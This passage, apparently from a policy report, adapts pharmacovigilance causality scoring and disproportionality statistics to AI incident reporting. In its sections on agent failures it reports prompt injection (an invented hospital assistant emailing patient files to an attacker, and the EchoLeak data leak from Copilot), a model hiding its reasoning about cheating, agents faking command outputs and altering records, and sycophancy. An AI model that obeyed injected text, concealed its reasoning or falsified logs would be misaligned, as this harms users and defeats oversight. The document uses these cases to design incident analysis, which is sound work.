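| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug can explain the event; a plausible response to stopping the drug; a specific, recognised type of reaction; a satisfactory rechallenge, if one is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; another explanation is unlikely; a reasonable response to stopping the drug |
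| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event; information about stopping the drug may be missing |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and a plausible explanation elsewhere |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data, and someone is looking for it or examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

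The centre suggests starting with "possible" or "probable", the most common results, and moving up or down until the criteria fit. In the Lyon case, an assessor will choose "possible" if they think the sleeping pill could equally explain the fainting, and "probable" if they think that explanation is unlikely. The case could never reach "certain", even after a positive rechallenge, because fainting is not specific enough.

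In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981), Naranjo, Busto and colleagues replaced the overall judgement with ten scored questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver damage from drugs, explains how to answer them. To score the Lyon case, suppose that the tablet's leaflet lists fainting, that the woman recovered after her doctors stopped the tablet, and that the hospital recorded very low blood pressure.

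| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | The woman's fainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | In the leaflet: +1 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Yes: +2 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 4. Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Nobody tried: 0 |
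| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 | 0 | The sleeping pill: −1 |
| 6. Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | Nobody tried: 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No test: 0 |
| 8. Did the reaction get worse with a higher dose or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Don't know: 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No: 0 |
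| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Low blood pressure: +1 |
| Total | | | | 4 |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The fainting is a "possible" reaction, one point short of "probable". If a second assessor thinks that nobody properly investigated the sleeping pill, question 5 scores 0 and the total rises to 5, or "probable". If the doctors ruled the pill out, the total is 7. LiverTox also allows a "yes" to question 4 without a rechallenge when the link is already well known and a rechallenge would be unethical. That would add two points for earlier knowledge that question 1 has already counted.

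Neither method covers whether the woman took the tablets correctly. According to the hospital's letter, she had taken twice the prescribed dose, so the tablets may well have caused the fainting even though nothing was wrong with them. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (2017), Varallo, Planeta and colleagues compared ten assessment methods and criticised all of them for leaving out medication errors. An AI report would likewise need to record misuse or faulty installation separately from causation.

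### How far assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Perfect agreement scores 1.

Naranjo and colleagues gave 63 published cases to two doctors and four pharmacists. Pairs of assessors agreed on 41% to 57% of cases when they used only general definitions of the four categories, and on 83% to 92% when they used the ten questions six weeks later. They disagreed most on question 5, about other causes.

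Later studies by other researchers found much lower agreement among reviewers using the Naranjo scale. LiverTox describes a 2008 study in which two reviewers assessed 225 suspected cases of liver damage with both that scale and RUCAM, a liver-specific scale. Mouton and colleagues compared the WHO-UMC system with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart that adapts Naranjo's questions. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested language models in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, and also measured agreement among three human experts who judged 337 pairs of drugs and reactions.

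| Study | Assessors and cases | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 6 assessors, 63 cases | General definitions | 0.21–0.37 |
| | | Naranjo | 0.69–0.86 |
| 2008 study in LiverTox | 2 assessors, 225 cases | Naranjo | 0.17 |
| | | RUCAM | 0.71 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 assessors, 48 cases | Liverpool | 0.27 |
| | | WHO-UMC | 0.61 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 4 assessors, 44 cases | Naranjo | 0.20 |
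| | | WHO-UMC | 0.36 |
| Ha and colleagues | 3 assessors, 337 pairs | WHO-UMC | 0.76 |

The studies used different cases and assessors, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. Three of the four assessors in the study by Varallo and colleagues were pharmacy students. But a detailed questionnaire doesn't guarantee agreement. All four of Mouton's assessors felt that the Liverpool flowchart led them towards "probable" when they thought a case was "definite". The better result for RUCAM suggests that questions about one kind of harm can work better than general ones. For AI, this favours separate questions for different harms, such as data leaks and dangerous medical advice.

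Joint practice also seems to help experts agree. In their first trial round, Ha's experts missed a kappa target of only 0.5. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.64 in a second round and 0.76 in the main study. Assessors at AI authorities in different countries would probably need similar practice on shared cases before anyone could compare their verdicts.

Assessors can also agree on a wrong answer. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that no definite standard exists for checking the answers. They compared their scale with expert opinion and another scale, which is reasonable but still checks one judgement against another.

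### Language models as assessors

The FDA received more than two million drug reports in 2025, too many for experts to assess each one closely. Researchers have therefore tested language models, with mixed results.

Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, gave GPT-5.2 a set of 723 FDA reports that people had scored with Naranjo's questions. The model chose the same final category as the human assessors in 45% of cases. They agreed almost perfectly on questions 4 and 6 to 9, but mainly because the reports lacked the necessary information and nearly every answer scored 0. On question 2, the assessors gave 0 in 99% of cases because the treatment dates were missing, while the model often inferred from the context that the drug came first and gave 2 points. That inference may be sensible, since people rarely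 blame a drug that the patient had not yet taken, but the extra 2 points are enough to move many cases up a category.

Heckmann and colleagues then raised agreement to 72% by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, for each case. They chose each setting by comparing the model's answers with the experts'. No single temperature worked best across all cases, and an assessor with a new case has no expert answers to compare against, so the 72% figure is a poor guide to how the model would perform in practice.

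Ha and colleagues chose 55 reports with complete treatment dates and tested four models from OpenAI and Google on the WHO-UMC categories. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the experts' majority verdict 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. It correctly labelled 91% of the "unlikely" pairs but only 28% of the "possible" ones, putting the rest in "probable" or "unlikely". Ha and colleagues suggest using models for a first sort and sending the cases the models label "possible" to experts, but most of the borderline cases would not reach an expert that way.

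In October, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) divided the work among four AI agents. One searched the medical literature, one checked the drug's label, one looked for objective evidence, and one assessed the clinical history. A junior human assessor read their output and assigned the Naranjo points. The final category matched the expert reference for 79% of 1,562 drug–event pairs, with a kappa of 0.59.

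That is better than the 45% for GPT-5.2 alone, but the two results are not comparable because MARCA's includes a person's judgement, apparently that of the person who drafted the reference scores. All the pairs scored 0 on five of the questions. One of the 215 reports supplied 371 pairs, almost a quarter of the total. The experts rated 867 pairs "doubtful", so a program that always answered "doubtful" would have been right 56% of the time. Kappa was only 0.27 on the question about other possible causes, the one that Naranjo's assessors had trouble with in 1981.

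Models did better at a narrower task. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had them pick the main suspect from a list of drugs. The models' picks matched one of the experts' suspects in 87% to 92% of cases, compared with 78% for the main suspect listed in the FDA reports. A match was fairly easy to get, because experts named more than one suspect in 28 of the 45 cases they could judge. Even so, the first reporter's choice of suspect is wrong often enough that a schema should let someone change it. For example, a report that first lists a hospital's AI assistant as the cause may later need to list the underlying model.

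All these tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so current systems may reason better, but they still can't supply a treatment date that nobody recorded. A more modest use would be to identify the reports that contain enough information to judge. *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022) reports that the FDA's algorithms did this better than other parts of causality assessment.

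*Trust but Verify*, by Ball, Talal and colleagues, describes how FDA safety reviewers welcomed software that finds duplicate reports but distrusted software that judges causes. A reviewer can check a suggested duplicate quickly by reading the two reports, but checking a causal judgment means repeating most of the assessment, and nobody has fully written down how experts do it. In an FDA study, three experts rated causality in reports on a five-point scale. Even after the ratings were merged into two groups, roughly "at least possible" and "unlikely or unassessable", all three agreed on only 61% of the reports.

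### AI medical devices in the FDA's database

By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). Reports of problems with them went into MAUDE, the agency's database for all medical devices, which was not designed for AI failures.

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices with AI. They found that the AI might have contributed in 108 (25%), while another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell. The 2025 study also found the database as a whole insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

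The database's structure explains part of the difficulty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found the relevant reports by searching for manufacturer and device names, then sorted them by an international list of problem codes. One of that list's 27 top-level categories covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, so a frozen screen and an algorithm that overlooks a tumour can fall into the same category.

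Suppose a hospital reports a missed breast cancer after a radiologist used AI to read the scan. To judge the AI's part, an assessor would need the scan, the software version, its sensitivity setting, what it showed on the screen, and whether the radiologist looked at the scan before or after seeing that result. A report that reads only "Device failed to detect lesion" includes none of this. A field for marking products that contain AI would make such reports easier to find, but it wouldn't show whether the AI was at fault.

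These findings rest on data from before the FDA began moving its reports into AEMS, the combined database it opened in March 2026. The share of uninformative reports may have changed since, but moving a report to a new database doesn't add a software version that the original form had no field for.

### Causes of an agent's failure

There is more to explain when an AI agent is involved, because it takes many steps and uses other software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other industries that treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. It sorts the causes into three groups, which the invented hospital case can illustrate.

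| Group | What it includes | In the hospital case | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to users and tools | The code doesn't remove hidden commands from patients' messages | Standing instructions, logs from the connecting code, system documents, and a history of changes |
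| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent receives | An attacker sends the message, and the assistant has an email tool that it doesn't need for sorting | Users' inputs, outside content, and each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The assistant treats text in a message as a command | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

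The model's reasoning, responses and actions can also help with the first two groups, and so can times and identification numbers. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" as a label for a visible fault in what the agent did, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

An assessor using Naranjo's scale for a patient on several drugs normally scores each drug and blames the highest-scoring one. That would be a poor rule for agents. In the hospital case, the files would have stayed where they were if the attacker had sent nothing, if the code had removed the hidden text, or if the assistant had had no email tool. Naming only the attacker would hide two faults that the software company can fix.

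In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could identify possible causes of all three kinds from public information. Without private records, however, they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults call for different repairs, so an outsider cannot judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate without knowing which one occurred.

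The model's written reasoning might answer this question, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide that reasoning. Investigators should therefore compare the reasoning with records that the agent can't alter. In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents faked command outputs and tried to change records, so a log kept outside the agent's reach would be much better evidence than the agent's own account.

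### Rollback and replay

For software, rolling back to an earlier version replaces dechallenge, and replaying the same input replaces rechallenge. Both are safer than the medical tests but have weaknesses as evidence.

Suppose that the software company restores last month's version of the hospital assistant and messages stop disappearing down the queue. The old version may be safer, or the attacker may have stopped. Doctors have the same problem with patients who would have recovered anyway. An update may also contain several changes, so a rollback can show that the update caused the harm without showing which part of it did. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem in combination.

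Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so replaying an input that led to a harmful answer may produce a good one. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. When Ha and colleagues ran the same cases five times at that setting, agreement between the runs had a kappa of 0.73 to 0.92, depending on the model and the instructions.

If an assistant fails once in 100 runs, the chance that 20 replays all go well is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82%. It would take 299 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The Naranjo scale deducts a point if a reaction doesn't return when the patient takes the drug again (a rechallenge). For AI, a deduction after one replay without a failure would make no sense, so a report should give the number of replays and failures instead of a yes or no.

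The replay must also use the same system. Ezell and colleagues propose that reports include the exact model and system version, along with settings such as temperature and the "seed" that starts the random choices. If the developer has withdrawn that version, a replay tests a different product.

Restoring the agent's surroundings is often harder. An agent may have read a web page that has since changed, or drawn on an earlier conversation. In July, OpenAI's agents read messages from hundreds of others, so replaying one of them alone would leave out part of what may have caused its behaviour. Failure to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that the system did not cause the harm unless the investigator has restored all of this.

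When the records are complete, however, investigators can learn more from replays than a doctor can from a rechallenge. Suppose the software company runs the hospital's queue 200 times with the attacker's message and 200 times without it. If the chest-pain message goes to the bottom in 124 of the runs with the attacker's message and 2 of the runs without it, the hidden text raises the failure rate from 1% to 62%. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre says that assessing a drug case cannot quantify how much the drug contributed, but replays of an AI system can quantify the effect of a suspected cause, at least for the part of the event that happened inside the software.

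### Keeping the evidence long enough

A replay is possible only while someone still has the inputs. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored.

Some incidents take much longer than 30 days to notice or trace. Anthropic needed about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. RubyGems waited four months to learn whose agents had flooded its site. Both cases involved the developers' own agents, and the developers evidently still had enough records to investigate. A hospital whose supplier deletes everything after 30 days might not. The AI Act's six-month minimum would cover both delays, though perhaps not the gradual attacks that worry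 Pustozerova and colleagues.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation may be necessary. They also recommend keeping logs longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. The objections are cost and privacy. The hospital assistant's full logs contain every patient's message, and storing them for years would create another set of files that an attacker could steal.

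A company could keep version numbers, settings, tool permissions and run numbers for years, because they take up little space and seldom reveal anything about a patient. It could delete conversations after some months unless a report arrives, in which case it would preserve everything connected with that report. Investigators who arrive after the conversations are deleted could not replay the event, but they could still find out which version was running and which other customers had it.

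Investigators can use the WHO-UMC label "conditional" for a case while they wait for the logs, and "unassessable" if the logs no longer exist. Counting the cases that move from "conditional" to "unassessable" would show regulators how often short retention periods prevent investigators from judging whether the product caused the harm.

### "Led to" and "probable"

The OECD's definition of an AI incident and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident both cover events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. That phrase describes how the system is connected to the harm. "Probable" describes how confident someone is that the connection exists, so "directly" and "indirectly" should not be read as stronger and weaker degrees of it.

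| Case | Connection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant emails forty patient files to an attacker | Direct | Very high: the logs show the emails |
| The assistant buries a message, and a man's treatment comes too late | Indirect: staff had to miss the message too | High for the delay, lower for the medical harm |
| A man becomes ill after following a chatbot's advice on diet | Fairly direct | Perhaps low: he may have had the illness already |

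How closely a product is connected to a harm is separate from how certain that connection is, so a form with a single scale from "direct" to "unlikely" would mix the two.

Each step in a long causal chain needs its own judgement. In the hospital case, suppose an expert is 95% sure that the hidden text caused the wrong ranking. If it did, the expert is 90% sure that the ranking caused the delay. If that is also true, the expert is 40% sure that the delay made the heart damage worse. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 34%. An overall verdict of "possible" would be fair to the man's family, but it would mislead the software company's engineers, who have a nearly certain fault to repair. These numbers are invented, and few experts could give such exact ones, but they could at least give a separate verdict on each step.

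The timing differs too, because a company has to decide within days whether an event is reportable, usually before anyone has run a replay or asked a cardiologist. If it had to show that the system "probably" caused the harm, many reports would arrive late or never. Drug companies report *suspected* reactions and leave the assessment for later, and AI rules would work better if they did the same. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, calls for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and an analysis of root causes, which at least allows for gaps in the first account.

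### Recording a judgement

A shared schema shouldn't have a single box for "cause". E2B already lets several people give their opinions on each drug and reaction, and an AI report could do the same for each step in the chain. The hospital's record might look like this after three months:

| Date | Who judged | Step | Method and evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Software company | Hidden text caused the wrong ranking | Staff opinion, before seeing the logs | Conditional |
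| 20 June | Software company | Same | 400 replays on the same version | Certain |
| 3 July | Cardiologist at the hospital | Delay made the heart damage worse | Expert opinion, from the medical file | Possible |
| 9 September | Outside investigator | Hidden text caused the wrong ranking | The company's replays and logs; the replays left out the assistant's memory | Probable |

The company's verdict of 20 June replaces its earlier one, which stays on the record. The investigator's verdict replaces neither, because it is a disagreement rather than a correction. Readers can see that the company and the investigator differ over the assistant's memory, which further replays could settle. They can also see that the software company was judging its own product. That is a reason to check its work but not to ignore it, since it may have been the only one with the logs in June.

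Each verdict should be recorded in the terms of the method that produced it. "Possible" means a score of 1 to 4 on Naranjo's scale, but in the WHO-UMC system it means that something else could also explain the harm. Converting both to a common percentage would suggest a precision that neither has. If a language model helped with an assessment, the record should include the model's version and whether a person set the final verdict. Whether a person did so also affects how to interpret MARCA's results.

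All this is a lot to ask of a small company in the first 72 hours, but it only needs to fill in the first row by then. A name, a date and the word "conditional" would be enough, as long as the company also preserves the logs that every later row depends on.

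## Finding a pattern in mixed reports

Few reports will get as much attention as the hospital case, so drug regulators also run statistics on the whole database. They look for disproportionality, which means that a product appears with one kind of harm more often than the other reports would lead them to expect. The arithmetic would work for AI with hardly any changes, but the reports are a harder problem because they will come from companies, users and journalists, who notice and report different things.

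### The two-by-two table

Suppose a shared database holds 100,000 AI reports, 1,000 of them about one chatbot model. An analyst wants to know whether that model tends to give dangerous advice about medication.

| | Dangerous medication advice | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | a = 25 | b = 975 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares dangerous advice's share of the reports about this model, 2.5%, with its share of the reports about the others, 0.2%.

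PRR = a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) = 12.4

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, and gives a similar result when the event is rare.

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = 12.7

A value of 1 means that the event is as common among this model's reports as among the others. Both ratios are unreliable when there are few reports. If an analyst expects 0.01 reports of some combination, a single report is 100 times the expected number.

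The information component (IC) reduces this problem by adding half a report to both the observed and expected numbers. In *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (2011), Norén, Hopstadius and Bate recommend this kind of correction, called "shrinkage", for searching large databases.

expected = 1,000 × 225 ÷ 100,000 = 2.25

IC = log₂ ((25 + 0.5) ÷ (2.25 + 0.5)) = 3.2

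A score of zero means the database holds about as many reports as expected. Each extra point doubles the ratio of actual to expected reports, so a score of 3.2 means about nine times the expected number. If there is one report where the analyst expected 0.01, shrinkage reduces the ratio from 100 to 2.9.

Analysts usually look at the lower end of the 95% interval, not at the IC itself. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* gives an approximate formula for it, in which O is the observed number of reports:

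lower limit = IC − 3.3 ÷ (O + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 ÷ (O + 0.5)^1.5

This subtracts about 0.7 when there are 25 reports and 3.8 when there is only one.

A fourth method, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, also uses shrinkage but estimates from the database how much to apply. It estimates how widely the observed-to-expected ratios normally vary across all combinations of product and event, then pulls each ratio towards the normal range. The pull is strong for a combination with two reports and barely noticeable for one with hundreds. This is called an "empirical Bayes" method because its starting assumption comes from the data. A single two-by-two table is not enough to calculate its result.

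Now suppose 15 of the 25 reports turn out to be duplicates, perhaps because several companies reported the same news story. The thresholds below are common ones listed in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by drug-safety researchers.

| Measure | Common threshold | With 25 reports | With 10 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-square (a test for chance) of at least 4 | 12.4 | 5.0 |
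| ROR | Lower limit above 1, with at least 3 reports | 12.7 (lower limit 8.3) | 5.1 (lower limit 2.7) |
| IC | Lower limit above 0 | 3.2 (lower limit 2.5) | 2.0 (lower limit 1.0) |
| Empirical Bayes | Lower limit of the 90% interval at least 2 | Needs the whole database | Needs the whole database |

The model still exceeds the thresholds for the first three measures, though by much less. If 19 of the reports had been duplicates, the measures would have disagreed. The ROR's lower limit would still be above 1, at 1.3, but the IC's lower limit would be just below 0.

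If duplicate reports were equally common throughout the database, they would not change the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), but they would make analysts too confident in it. Duplicates do more harm when they are concentrated on one product and one event, as they probably would be after a widely reported AI failure.

### Flags, signals and risks

A result above the threshold is only a "signal of disproportionate reporting", or flag. It becomes a signal in the full sense only when someone judges that it deserves investigation. Risk is distinct from both and depends on how likely the harm is among the product's users and how severe it would be.

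Of the 985 reports about the invented model, 10 are genuine reports of dangerous advice. Without exposure figures, these counts don't show how often the model gives such advice.

The ratio can't rank models by safety either. If another developer's model did twice as much harm of every kind, it would receive twice as many reports of each kind, and its PRR would be the same. If the first developer fixed most of its model's other faults, so that the other reports fell from 975 to 300, the PRR for dangerous advice would rise from 5 to 16, even though the model would be safer and its advice about medication no worse.

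A flag also does not prove that the model caused any harm. Its users may ask about medication more often and have more illnesses to begin with because the developer advertises it for health questions. Ball and colleagues list the lack of a control group among the reasons FDA experts still read the cases behind the statistics. Some researchers outside the agencies use these ratios to claim causes, estimate how often reactions occur or compare the safety of drugs. The review of disproportionality methods criticizes this practice, which has become known as "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

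### Masking, publicity and coding splits

Masking occurs when a product with a very large number of reports hides a problem with another product. Suppose that a second chatbot adds 2,000 reports to the invented database, half of them about dangerous medication advice. Such advice now makes up 1.2% of the reports about models other than the first, up from 0.2%. The first model's PRR falls from 5.0 to 0.9, although neither the model nor its reports have changed. An analyst can check for masking by recalculating the ratio without the second chatbot. This check would matter more for AI than for most drugs, because a handful of chatbots probably account for a large share of all use.

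Publicity can raise the PRR or leave it unchanged, depending on what the news covers. If general bad press doubles every kind of report about the model, the PRR stays at 5.0. If the press covers only the model's medical advice, and only reports about that advice double, the PRR rises to about 10. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* also lists the severity of a reaction and the time since a drug's launch among the influences on what people report. A new AI model gets most of its press attention in its first weeks.

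A change in the number of reports is even easier to misread. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that monitoring such changes can reveal a bad batch of a medicine or a new form of abuse that disproportionality analysis might miss. But it warns that the number can also jump because of rising sales, unfounded scares, duplicate reports or a cluster of cases published in medical journals.

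Coding also affects the results. Suppose coders file four of the model's ten genuine reports under "dangerous advice", three under "medical error" and three under "missed emergency". If they divide the other models' 200 reports in the same proportions, the PRR for each term is still about 5. But each term has so few reports that the lower limit of its IC is below 0, so an analyst who relies on the IC would see no flag.

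The agency's guideline suggests combining terms if someone reporting a single patient without a specialist's help could not be expected to know which to choose. Most people reporting a chatbot's bad advice would have that difficulty with these three terms.

Splitting similar incidents between categories causes a worse problem when the category depends on the source of the report. If one developer's complaint form offers "dangerous advice" and everyone else's offers "medical error", that developer's model will have a very high ratio for "dangerous advice" only because of the form. A shared vocabulary would prevent this if everyone applied it the same way.

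### Performance on known drug reactions

Researchers test these methods on drugs whose side effects are already known. As with duplicate detection, they measure precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of known reactions that get flagged), which they usually call sensitivity. They also measure how long a method takes to flag a reaction. According to the European Medicines Agency, disproportionality has detected many reactions earlier than other methods in use, but not every type of reaction.

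The choice of statistic seems to matter less than the threshold. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, which summarises a large European research project, concludes that analysts can choose a statistic mainly for ease of use and interpretation. The threshold determines how early a flag appears and how many flags staff have to check. A low threshold can produce so many false alarms that staff have less time for real problems.

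To reduce false alarms, the agency recommends raising the minimum number of reports needed for a flag rather than the minimum ratio. Studies have found some correlation between the ratios and the true relative risks, so a high minimum ratio would tend to miss reactions that a drug makes only moderately more common.

Some researchers require all four methods to agree. *Safety analysis of Oseltamivir and Baloxavir Marboxil after market approval*, a study of two flu drugs, does this to reduce false positives. The threshold is stricter, but the four results aren't independent evidence because every method uses the same reports. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* goes further and keeps only the flags that appear in both the FDA's data and the public version of the WHO's. This protects better against the quirks of one database, though it helps less if both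 contain copies of the same cases.

The sensitivity and precision of a method depend on which known reactions the researchers choose and which database they search. The agency therefore treats these figures as a way to compare methods within one database, and advises each organisation to test its methods on its own data. AI authorities would also need a reference set of known failures, and could begin with those that developers have confirmed, such as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's office assistant. Until they had a reasonable number of such cases, they could only guess at a threshold based on those used in medicine.

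The precision of these methods also appears to fall the longer a drug has been on the market. Developers replace AI models so quickly that a model might be in use only during the early period, when the methods work best. But it might also be replaced before there are enough reports for the methods to flag a problem.

### Pooling reports from companies, users and the press

A company may report only what the law requires, a user may report whatever upset them, and a newspaper prints what its readers will find striking. Some of these differences cancel out. Suppose the chance of someone reporting an event is the product of two factors, one for the model (how readily its users complain) and one for the kind of event (how noticeable it is). Each factor then appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the reporting odds ratio (ROR), so it cancels out and the analyst doesn't need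 to know it.

Differences in reporting rates do not cancel out when people are unusually ready to report one event with one model, as after news coverage of its medical mistakes. Pooling sources can also produce a false alarm when nothing unusual is happening in any of them. In this invented example, the event is emotional distress, which users report often and companies rarely report.

| Source | This model: distress reports | Other models: distress reports | PRR |
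|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Companies | 1 of 100 (1%) | 900 of 90,000 (1%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 1,900 of 100,000 (1.9%) | 4.8 |

The model is no different from its rivals in either source. It has a PRR of 4.8 in the pooled data because 90% of its reports come from users, compared with 10% for the other models. An analyst could easily flag a popular consumer chatbot by mistake this way when comparing it with software that only businesses use.

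Pooling reports on different versions of a model can hide a real change. Suppose that 900 of the first model's 985 reports concern the old version and 85 concern the new one. Suppose also that two of the ten reports of dangerous advice concern the old version and eight concern the new one. Compared with the other models, the old version then has a PRR of 1.1 and the new one a PRR of 47. A developer who saw only the pooled PRR of 5.0 might not realise that the problem came from the latest update.

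Analysts can deal with such differences through subgroup analysis, which gives a separate result for each source or version, or stratification, which combines those results into one adjusted figure. In tests on large drug databases, subgroup analysis consistently did better, and dividing reports by patients' age and by country was the most promising. The European Medicines Agency warns that small databases may not benefit. The AI Incident Database is so small that splitting it by source, model and version would leave almost no reports in most groups. It seems sensible to separate sources from the start and versions once there are enough reports.

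Drug regulators have treated reports differently depending on their source. For example, an older draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency describes regular screening of reports from healthcare professionals. For AI, analysing only professionals' reports would lose too much information, because users are often the only people who see what a chatbot told them.

Comparisons within one source are least affected by differences in reporting thresholds. If dangerous advice makes up a growing share of users' complaints after an update, while the complaint form and the amount of press coverage stay the same, the update deserves investigation. The pattern is more convincing if it also appears in company reports, as long as the two sets of reports describe different events. Its absence from company reports means little if companies only have to report injuries. Press reports can establish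 that a new kind of failure exists, and sometimes describe it in great detail, but the number of stories depends too much on what editors find interesting to show how common the failure is.

### Reports from the people affected

Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has led several papers on what ordinary users' reports can show. In the position paper *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) criticise existing AI incident databases for collecting mostly news events about any AI system. Adding these up gives rough counts by type and severity, but little detail about how one system behaves.

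In one proposed system, people affected by a particular AI product report their own experiences. An administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain results lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator. A developer can withdraw a faulty update immediately but may prefer to ignore the evidence. An outsider has less information and no control over the product, but it can sue or publicise the problem.

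The case for analysing reports together rests partly on comparing two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. As far as Dai and colleagues know, patterns in these complaints have not led to new enforcement or legislation, although academics have found worrying trends in them. Staff who monitor VAERS, the vaccine database, look for reactions that people report unusually often, and have discovered several side effects. If a shared AI form were used only to forward complaints to developers, they could resolve every complaint without anyone noticing a common fault.

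Social media already reveals some patterns in AI failures, but unreliably. After the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, users posted so many striking examples that OpenAI withdrew it within about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed spiritual delusions. Their stories reached national magazines but led to no comparable response. The delusions were probably harder to fix, since no single update had caused them. But Dai and colleagues also suspect that individual stories on Reddit put less pressure on the company than a wave of similar posts on Twitter. Faults that affect few people, or that are less interesting to post about, would get even less attention.

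The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its proposal. People can coordinate false complaints, and the people most affected may never hear of the form. Developers do not have to act on what they learn, and independent projects often run out of money.

A few frequent reporters can also skew the results. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors' comments on software that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors at a large American hospital system. Only 55 of the doctors left written comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467. The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the rest by topic. Medication errors formed the largest group, with 72 comments, followed by problems specific to sleep medicine, with 67.

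The group of sleep medicine comments appears to come from one specialist who commented very often. The problems were real, but the number of comments doesn't show that the software was worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. Counting how many different doctors raised each problem would have shown this. Each AI incident report should therefore include a code for the reporter, so that analysts can count reporters without learning their names. The other 415 doctors sent no comments, but they may have corrected mistakes in the notes without telling anyone.

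### Testing while reports arrive

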